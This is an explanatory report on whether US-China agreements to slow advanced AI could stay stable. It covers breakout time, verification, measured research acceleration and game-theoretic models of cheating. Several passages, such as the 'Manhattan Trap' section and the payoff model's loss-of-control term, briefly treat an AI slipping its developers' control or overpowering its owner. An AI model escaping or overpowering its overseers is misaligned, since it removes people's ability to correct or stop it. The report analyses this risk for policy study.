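# Breakout Incentives and the Stability of AI Agreements When a Small Lead Could Be Decisive

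## The question and the terms it uses

In arms control, breakout is a rapid move from compliance with an agreement to a capability that the agreement forbids. A state can break out secretly or openly. The term is most familiar from nuclear diplomacy, but AI policy researchers now apply it to a type of agreement that does not yet exist. Under such an agreement, the United States, China and perhaps other powers would slow the development of advanced AI and monitor one another's compliance.

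Suppose a country a few months ahead in AI could turn its lead into overwhelming power over every other country. Every government would then have a strong reason to want an AI agreement, because without one it might lose everything to a rival. It would also have a strong reason to break the agreement, because a few months of undisturbed work could give it the decisive lead. Both reasons become stronger as the value of a small lead increases.

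*The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, identifies a similar problem in the case for racing to build superhuman AI. According to Mateusz's summary in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, people who recommend a race assume that the first state to build such AI gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. The report argues that these two premises also imply the worst dangers of the race. One is a first strike, since a government that expects to lose may attack while it still can.

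A stable agreement is still possible, because even a huge prize does not make cheating sensible if the cheat has almost no chance of winning it and faces heavy punishment for trying. Much therefore depends on how valuable a lead of months is, how long a breakout takes, and how quickly rivals can detect and stop it. A government that does not want to cheat may still do so, or leave the agreement, if it fears the other side is about to.

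### Decisive advantage and the technology behind it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals and keep them from recovering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the definition that Mateusz quotes, the holder has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Even a very large lead can fall short of this. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own bomb. Mateusz adds the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political result it wanted. Other writers use different terms for much the same idea. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner,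 a former OpenAI employee, writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

Mateusz also separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that some possible AI system could give a superpower this kind of advantage. The second is that a particular country could build it soon enough, under present conditions, to justify the effort. A person can accept the first claim and still doubt that anyone will have such a system in the next ten years. But governments' beliefs matter as much as the facts for the stability of a deal, because a state that wrongly expects to win everything will be as tempted to break the deal as one that is right.

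The technology in question is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. American official usage has made the term ambiguous. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". When the White House announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, it means a dialogue about AI in general.

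An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Each generation of systems helps to design a better one, which then does the next round of research better and faster. A company can run many copies of an AI system at once, and each copy works much faster than a human researcher. This is the usual argument for thinking that a short lead could matter so much. Suppose, for illustration, that two projects are three months apart and that automated research makes the leader ten times faster. By the time the follower automates its own research, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace. The think tank IFP, in a 2026 report on automated AI research, cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of such research at 2028 or earlier. IFP also allows that full automation might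 only sustain the current rate of progress, in which case the lead would stay at three months.

Research of this kind needs compute, the hardware that trains and runs AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022 that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in AI training. A chip twice as fast counts as two, so analysts can add up different kinds of chips. The unit is crude because it reflects only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's later H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and so counts as one, but it has more memory and runs large models faster.

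Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Negotiators care about compute because it is bulky, expensive and countable, which makes it easier to verify than research ideas, which can be sent by email. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes a low-tech way to do this. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the sites and read-only access to internal messages, code and records of what the computers are doing. To find projects outside those companies, governments would get production and sales records from the few firms that make advanced chips, compare the total with the compute each side has declared, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for any that is undeclared. The paper points out that American and Russian inspectors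 spent more than two decades counting warheads by hand on each other's bases.

They wrote in reply to sceptics who think that a determined state could fool technical monitors on its chips, for example by faking the workloads the monitors see. Placing human inspectors in the building is a fair answer to that worry. Inspectors are less help against a covert project (prohibited AI development that a party hides from the others), because the party won't invite them to a site it hasn't declared. Detecting such a project depends entirely on chip accounting and spies.

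### How a deal can end

An agreement to limit AI could fail through a hidden violation, in which a party stays in the deal and keeps receiving its benefits while running a covert project. The Soviet Union did this with Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme it ran while party to the treaty banning such weapons.

An agreement could also fail through a sudden open breakout, in which a party stops complying and rushes to acquire the forbidden capability, betting that the others will be too slow or too timid to stop it. North Korea expelled international inspectors at the end of 2002, and within about two months it had restarted the reactor that made its plutonium.

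A party could also leave by staged withdrawal, which means leaving openly and in steps. It could give notice, comply a little less each month, or return to earlier positions in a way the parties had arranged in advance. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left in June 2002.

These endings pose different problems for the other parties. Stopping a covert project depends almost entirely on detecting it. An open breakout is visible, but governments that may disagree about how to respond must decide quickly. Staged withdrawal gives everyone time, but if computers and knowledge have accumulated during the agreement, the parties may restart the race at a faster pace than before. Analysts call that stockpile a compute overhang.

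### Breakout time and response time

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time means the weeks or months that a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share in stages. Anyone who knows how many centrifuges a country has, how good they are and how much partly enriched uranium it has in store can work out how long the job would take. The 2015 agreement with Iran put limits on both the machines and the stockpile, and American officials said that this stretched Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. (Turning the material into a working weapon takes longer still.)

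A year was attractive because it gave other governments time to respond. Response time is the time that rivals need to detect a violation, decide what to do and act. Suppose that inspectors take four months to become sure of a violation, governments argue for two, and sanctions or sabotage take another three to work, for a response time of nine months. A government with a breakout time of twelve months would be caught and stopped before it finished, and if it knows this, it has little reason to start. If the breakout time were six months, the same response would come too late.

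For an AI agreement, breakout time runs from the start of a violation to the point where rivals can no longer undo its result. The uranium needed for one bomb is a definite quantity, but no one can say how many H100-equivalents, running for how many months, would give a project a decisive strategic advantage, or whether any number would. Better research methods would also shorten breakout time over the life of the agreement, because the same chips would achieve more each year.

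The stakes of a successful breakout also differ. A state that acquires its first bomb becomes harder to attack, but other nuclear powers can still deter it. Mateusz says an AI race would be unlike earlier arms races because people do not expect nuclear or biological weapons to guarantee complete world domination. If a violator of an AI agreement did achieve such domination, its rivals would by definition be unable to reverse it. They would therefore want a wide margin between response time and breakout time, and they would have to set it with poor knowledge of both.

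### Forecasts and recommendations

Much of the thinking about AI agreements takes the form of scenarios. A scenario forecast is a dated story of what its writers expect to happen, in which each event follows from earlier ones. *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, was a scenario forecast. The group calls its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the result as a "wish list". In Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that will probably not listen.

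Plan A is advice, not a forecast, so it is no worse if governments ignore it, though the forecast in *AI 2027* may then look better. Plan A would be bad advice if two governments followed it exactly and then found, halfway through, that each would do better by cheating. Because Plan A scripts every character's moves, a reader has to ask at each step whether a real government in that position would want to make the same move.

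A scenario is well suited to that sort of check because writing one means putting numbers and dates side by side, which makes contradictions visible. Suppose that in a scenario superintelligence takes one year of secret work, and inspectors need eighteen months to find a hidden data centre. If nobody cheats, the scenario needs to explain why. CFG's *The future of AI* uses scenarios for a related purpose. It offers five, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against several futures. CFG says the aim is to clarify what follows from different assumptions rather than to predict a single outcome.

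A scenario cannot show how likely its assumptions are. Adding events to it makes it more vivid but less likely. If a scenario needs ten independent events, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent (0.8^10), even though each one looks probable. Evidence on likelihood has to come from data on AI progress, estimates of what a state could hide, and the record of earlier treaties.

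### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits on it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The two official statements, both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

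Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan for the dialogue in November. The two sides would compare how they test models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

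Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. They did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, Bessent announced the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

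So, strictly speaking, there is no agreement yet to break out of. There is some pressure to change that. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, and Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and also that the United States extend its lead, partly through tighter chip controls, to gain time and leverage. An American official could reasonably do both, but a Chinese official might see the effort to extend the lead as a reason to doubt the work on verification.

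*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, as a voluntary commitment by six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Those that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord is not a treaty and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". China is not a party to it, and it gives no foreign government inspection rights.

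## Whether a lead of months could become decisive

A government can turn a few months' lead in AI into lasting control over its rivals only if several things happen in turn. Its better AI has to speed up its AI research enough to widen the lead. The wider lead has to give it weapons or wealth that its rivals cannot match. It then has to use these in time to stop the rivals from catching up. If any of these steps fails, the country has better AI than its rivals, which is worth having, but no decisive strategic advantage.

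The evidence is best at the start of this sequence, where researchers have measured how much AI speeds up AI research, though their results conflict. Claims about how very advanced AI would affect the balance of power rest mostly on argument. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 300 sources and reported that experts disagree on how far even human-level AI would alter existing power structures.

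### The gap between the United States and China

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, said that month that Chinese models might be only months behind.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, shows roughly how much AI improves in seven months. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose from 150.0 in August 2025, set by OpenAI's GPT-5, to 158.6 in March 2026, set by GPT-5.4 Pro. A country seven months behind would have had something like GPT-5 when its rival had GPT-5.4 Pro. That is a real difference in quality, but nobody thinks it would have let one country subdue the other. The argument that a small lead could be decisive concerns a later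 period, when AI might improve far more in seven months.

Estimates of the gap compare released models. Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that American companies also have stronger models that they keep for internal use. The true gap may therefore be wider than the published scores suggest.

A gap in model quality is also different from a gap in power. A test score measures how good one copy of a model is, but how much work a country gets out of the model depends on whether its factories, laboratories and armed forces can use the results, and on how many copies it can run, which is limited by its compute and electricity. Two regions can therefore be equally far behind in months but have very different prospects of catching up. Negele and colleagues put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the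 frontier, about the same as the estimate for China. Yet Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and they write that it lacks China's industrial scale, talent pool and centralised decision-making.

### Measurements of faster AI research

The most detailed look inside an AI company comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

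The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

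Google reached a different conclusion about its own work. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the research, but humans remained involved. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

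The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because AI can do a great deal of a lab's work without the lab advancing much faster. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project then takes 64 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. If the researchers were mainly waiting for computers to run their experiments, the saving could be close to zero. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer evidence than the October report. But "a major factor" is not quantified, and the October finding is still the better evidence on Google's overall pace.

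The most striking numbers come from OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fits two straight lines to the record. The loss (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each further reduction normally takes more compute than the last.

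A forum user who writes as gw offers a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computers it already had. The data fit this quite well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. If gw is right, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, and it should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

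Even if the break is real, a sevenfold change in loss is not a sevenfold change in what models can do. Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Two broad capability indexes also do not show the break seen in the loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch.

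Together, the measurements make it plausible that AI research at one leading company is running somewhere between slightly faster and three times as fast. None shows a tenfold speed-up, and none covers a Chinese company.

### Whether faster research widens the lead

When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger lead in capability. If Chinese companies stay seven months behind while the American pace doubles, their lag equals fourteen months of progress at the old rate. It equals about ten months if the pace is multiplied by 1.4, METR's lower figure, and about twenty if it is multiplied by 2.9.

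A lead keeps growing only if progress speeds up further progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, mentions that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

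Whether this happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that AI of twice the quality does twice as much research a month. Let r be the number of times quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 2 the factor is 0.71, so if one doubling takes six months, the next takes a little over four and the one after that three. With r = 1 every doubling takes six months, and with r = 0.5 each takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows and the explosion ends.

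Suppose a rival with the same resources begins the same process seven months later. If r = 1, the leader's AI stays about 2.2 times as good as the rival's throughout. If r = 2, it is 2.3 times as good when the rival begins, nearly four times as good after six months, and nine times as good after ten. A seven-month lead can therefore remain a small, stable advantage or keep growing, depending on r. Nobody has measured r, because no lab has fully automated its research. Limited compute for experiments would lower it.

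Methods also spread, because researchers publish and change jobs, spies steal, and a follower can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's. Anthropic evidently thinks its knowledge would be useful to others, because it described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The spread of methods is less reassuring if the leader is a covert project, which would publish nothing and might employ few people. Rivals could steal from it only after they had found it.

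### From better AI to economic and military power

A lead of months would produce economic dominance only if growth became extraordinarily fast. Suppose that advanced AI lets an economy double every year, far faster than any large economy has ever grown, and that an equally large rival starts the same growth seven months later. The leader's economy would then be 1.5 times the size of its rival's. That is a big advantage, but larger gaps between great powers have closed before. If output doubled every month, the leader's economy would be 128 times as large. For a lead of months to be decisive, growth would have to be closer to this second case, in which factories build more factories within weeks.

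Turning an AI lead into military power would also require building and testing weapons, which can take years. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb with almost unlimited money and wartime urgency, and the F-35 fighter took nearly fourteen years from the main contract to its first operational squadron. Much of that time went on testing, construction and training, which better designs shorten only partly. AI might direct robots that build and test much faster than people do, but someone would first have to make those robots in factories that satellites can see.

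Cyberattack is the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured and can be used within days. A country with much better AI might break into its rival's data centres and military networks, delay the rival's AI programme, and so extend its own lead. But defenders have AI too, and they usually restore damaged systems. The attacker would have to repeat the sabotage indefinitely or follow it with military force to make the advantage permanent, and a nuclear-armed victim might respond to the first attack with missiles.

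### Nuclear deterrence

A state that can still destroy several of the leader's cities can refuse to be dominated, so Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all. They argue that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires "a battery of demanding technical conditions". They cite Coates, who judges such an advantage unlikely.

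The argument that AI could meet these conditions starts with finding the weapons. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive because an attacker does not know where they are. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and intercepted messages to track them all at once. It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders and guide interceptors against the few missiles that were still launched. The leader would not need each of these to work perfectly on its own.

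But the combination has to be nearly perfect. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attack has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one, two survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them is only about 13 per cent (0.98^100). A leader couldn't rehearse such an attack on the real target, so it would be risking its own cities on the first attempt.

This calculation treats the launchers as independent. A more worrying possibility is that one successful attack on a command network could disable all 100 together. Nuclear states have prepared for something like this for decades. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed, and hackers cannot delete these letters. States that fear AI could add decoys, build more launchers or give commanders more freedom to fire. All three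 measures make a disarming strike harder, but giving commanders more freedom also makes an accidental war more likely.

A patient leader might achieve dominance without attacking, by growing richer and better armed until resistance is pointless. This seems more plausible than conquest, because nuclear weapons deter invasion but do little to stop a rival from growing stronger. It is slow, however, which gives rivals time to catch up, steal technology or form alliances, unless the lead keeps widening as described for r = 2. Superhuman AI might also find a weapon that no one has thought of, but a government would be rash to break a treaty in the hope of that.

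### Consequences for an agreement

If a lead of months is unlikely to be decisive, a government gains less by cheating on an AI agreement, but the agreement also seems less urgent. Governments can still have reasons for a deal other than fear of a rival. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because alignment is uncertain. A government that shares this worry has a reason to slow down regardless of who is ahead, and a reason not to cheat, because a secret project could lose control of its own AI. If both governments share the worry, a deal based on it is more stable than one based on fear of a decisive lead.

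Even leaders who doubt that a lead could be decisive may be tempted to cheat. Patell and Guest point out that a rival of the United States need not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the Americans are about to get it, or that they would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose Chinese leaders put these chances at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, each given the ones before. The probability of all three is then 10 per cent. That may be too low to justify a war, but it could justify a secret AI project as insurance. Writers differ widely on how likely a preventive attack would be.

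Governments can also misread each other's companies. When DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at Go, Chinese military researchers treated a private firm's achievement as a sign of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest quote. Beijing could read a sevenfold acceleration in an OpenAI graph the same way, even if gw is right that it shows a company clearing its backlog. Pachocki published the graph to help AI developers agree on common limits. A government that takes it as proof that the decisive moment is near may want such limits more urgently but trust them less.

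## What game theory and bargaining theory predict

A government may want a secret AI project as insurance even if it thinks a decisive lead is unlikely, and one that expects such a lead may still find cheating too dangerous. Either government has to weigh what it would gain from a lead, the chance of exposure, the danger of the AI itself and the value of the agreement. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers ways to compare these factors. Bargaining theory addresses the related question of why states fail to reach or keep deals that would leave all of them better off. Both help to show which beliefs would make an agreement hold, though neither can reveal what a real government believes.

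### A simple model of cheating

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. A government has a deal that is worth C to it while the deal lasts. If it starts a covert project, it has a chance p of finishing before its rivals find out. Finishing brings victory, worth V, unless the government loses control of its own AI. The chance of that is r, and it brings disaster, worth D. If the rivals find the project in time, they punish the cheat and leave it with P. Cheating pays when

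p[(1 − r)V + rD] + (1 − p)P > C

Suppose V is 100, D is −100, P is 20 and C is 50. With no danger of losing control (r = 0), a finished project is worth 100, and cheating is the better choice once p, the chance of staying hidden, exceeds (50 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 37.5 per cent. If r is 0.2, a finished project is worth only 60 on average, and p has to exceed 75 per cent. If r is 0.3, it is worth 40 on average, less than the 50 the deal is worth, so the government would not cheat even if it were certain of staying hidden.

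| What the government believes | Average value of a finished project | Cheating pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 100 | 37.5% |
| r = 0.2 | 60 | 75% |
| r = 0.3 | 40 | never |
| r = 0, victory worth 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3% |
| r = 0, deal worth only 30 | 100 | 12.5% |
| r = 0.3, deal worth only 30 | 40 | 50% |

If victory means a decisive strategic advantage, it might be worth 1,000 instead of 100. A government with no fear of losing control would then cheat even if its rivals had a 95 per cent chance of finding the project. Fear of the AI would do little to deter cheating at those stakes, because r would have to exceed 86 per cent before the deal looked better than a finished project, or just under half if disaster is worth −1,000. Harsher punishment also deters less when the prize is larger. Lowering P to −100, perhaps because rivals would sabotage or destroy the cheat's computers,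 raises the chance of escaping detection needed to make cheating worthwhile from 37.5 to 75 per cent when victory is worth 100, but only from 3 to 14 per cent when it is worth 1,000.

Distrust lowers the value of the deal. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival breaking out first, and expects to be left with nothing if that happens, would value the deal at 30 instead of 50. With r at zero, the threshold for cheating falls to 12.5 per cent. The effect is more troubling at r = 0.3, where the danger from the AI had removed any reason to cheat. Now the government will cheat if its chance of success is better than even.

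### Breakout time and response time

A breakout succeeds only if breakout time is shorter than response time, so p is the probability that it is. If a breakout takes twelve months and the response is equally likely to take anywhere from four to fourteen months, the cheat has a 20 per cent chance of success. That is below 37.5 per cent, so the deal holds even at r = 0. If better research methods then cut breakout time to eight months, the chance rises to 60 per cent and the deal fails, even though the inspectors are as good as before.

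The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how quickly this could happen. In Gan's example, a country six months behind the leader at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, which means copying methods the leader has already found. If the leader pauses, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. But compute doubles every six months during the pause, even if both sides obey the rules, so a secret project that starts later has more compute to use. If the follower started one two years into the pause, it could catch up in 5.74 months.

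A shorter window calls for more monitoring, which costs more. Gan finds that a deal can last only while each country gains enough from it to cover the cost of the monitoring needed to prevent cheating. In the example, the gain no longer covers that cost once the window falls below 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start. If both sides commit to equal, verified safety research, the deal lasts until month 25.5. Plan A, Gan's test case, has a sixty-month pause, which is longer than the deal lasts in any of these cases.

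These dates depend on the payoffs Gan assumes for each government and on the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained race, so they are not forecasts. A government that thought the risk much lower would gain less from the deal and pay for less monitoring. The dates also assume that compute keeps doubling, so an agreement that limited chip production would delay them. The deal weakens every month if the stock of computers grows and inspectors do not improve, and this conclusion is more reliable than the dates.

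In Gan's model, a closely matched follower also catches up sooner. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### The case that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence is too dangerous for a rational state to race for. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, the premises behind racing, which are that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and that states are well informed and put their own survival first.

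A rival that saw an American project nearing success would have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories. It might not attack if it failed to grasp what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to hide its progress, but that is hard for a project of that size. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety. Good security would stop China from keeping pace by stealing the research, but that would give China more reason to use force.

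Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of a state losing control of superintelligence is greater if superintelligence would be decisive, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is. An AI that can defeat a great power's armed forces can also defeat its owner's. To be decisive, its capability would also have to rise too fast for any rival to keep up, which leaves engineers little time to check whether their methods of control still work. Even an obedient AI would be dangerous, because the few people who command it could overpower the rest of their own country, and so an American project to defend democracy might end it.

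Yet fear can push a state into the race, as one of their examples shows. An American government thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, with results as bad for the United States as losing control. It therefore builds, preferring a 10 per cent chance of disaster to a 20 per cent one. To make holding back look safer, an agreement would have to convince Washington, through inspections for example, that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent.

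### Prisoner's dilemma and trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a trust dilemma, each side does better by cheating only if the other cheats. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each would rather have a share of the stag, and leaves only if he expects the others to leave.

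The table shows what one state gets in each case. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and the prisoner's dilemma changes one of them.

| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 10 | 10 |
| It cheats and its rival complies | 2 | 12 |
| Both cheat | 1 | 1 |
| It complies and its rival cheats | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a state does better to comply as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is complying. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. That conclusion depends heavily on a lone cheat gaining little. If cheating alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival was complying. At 9.9 it would have to be 91 per cent sure, and above 10 no amount of confidence would be enough.

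The gain from being the only cheater depends in turn on r. In the payoff model, a finished project is worth 100 − 200r and the deal is worth 50, so a state that was sure of success would prefer the deal only if r were above 25 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds at a much smaller risk because they assume that states want to survive, not to dominate. If victory is worth no more than the deal (V = 50), any risk at all makes cheating unattractive, and if it is worth 60, a risk of about 6 per cent is enough. So their conclusion holds only if r is high or governments have modest ambitions. They quote Amodei's hope that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", which suggests that some Americans value victory well above a deal.

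The other dangers of a race are weaker deterrents. The threat of war deters a covert project only if rivals are likely to discover it in time. Concentrated power may look like a benefit to the people who would hold it. The risk to liberal democracy would not deter an authoritarian ruler, though he might well fear the officials who ran the project.

Both governments also have to believe that r is high. If Washington puts it at 30 per cent and Beijing at 5, Washington won't want to cheat, but Beijing will cheat if its chance of success is above 43 per cent. Once Washington suspects this, it values the deal less. If the value falls to 30, Washington too will cheat when its chance of success is better than even. Washington can't settle the matter by asking Beijing, because a government that planned to cheat would also say it feared losing control.

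*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a global halt, expects other countries to sign "once they understand AI risks better". They may, but a government could also study the risks and decide that it can manage them. Successful safety research during a pause might encourage this by lowering r, which removes a reason for restraint. In Gan's model, shared safety research has the opposite effect because it makes cooperation more valuable. The payoff model allows for both effects. If the research cuts r from 0.3 to zero and the deal is still worth 50, a government that would never have cheated now cheats once its chance of success passes a threshold of 37.5 per cent. If the research also raises the value of the deal to 80, the threshold is 75 per cent.

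In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that the trust dilemma is only one of four possible situations. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear it somewhat less, they may face a trust dilemma. When one state is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other races because it sees a small chance to overtake. When the two are almost level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race, even if they expect the race to end in one.

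This last result counts against the idea that evenly matched states make the best treaty partners. Roussel and colleagues also find that states race more readily when they are sure that superintelligence is possible, because doubt about whether anyone can win makes a pause more attractive. Evidence of rapid progress could therefore make a deal harder to reach, unless it also raises the fear of catastrophe. They argue that this fear is rising, and cite open letters, expert surveys and opinion polls. These are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing would do if they had a winning project.

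### Buying off a laggard

In all of these models, the agreement requires both sides to stop. A different bargain would let the leader continue and give the laggard benefits for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models such a bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and got help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help and checks that these states keep their promise.

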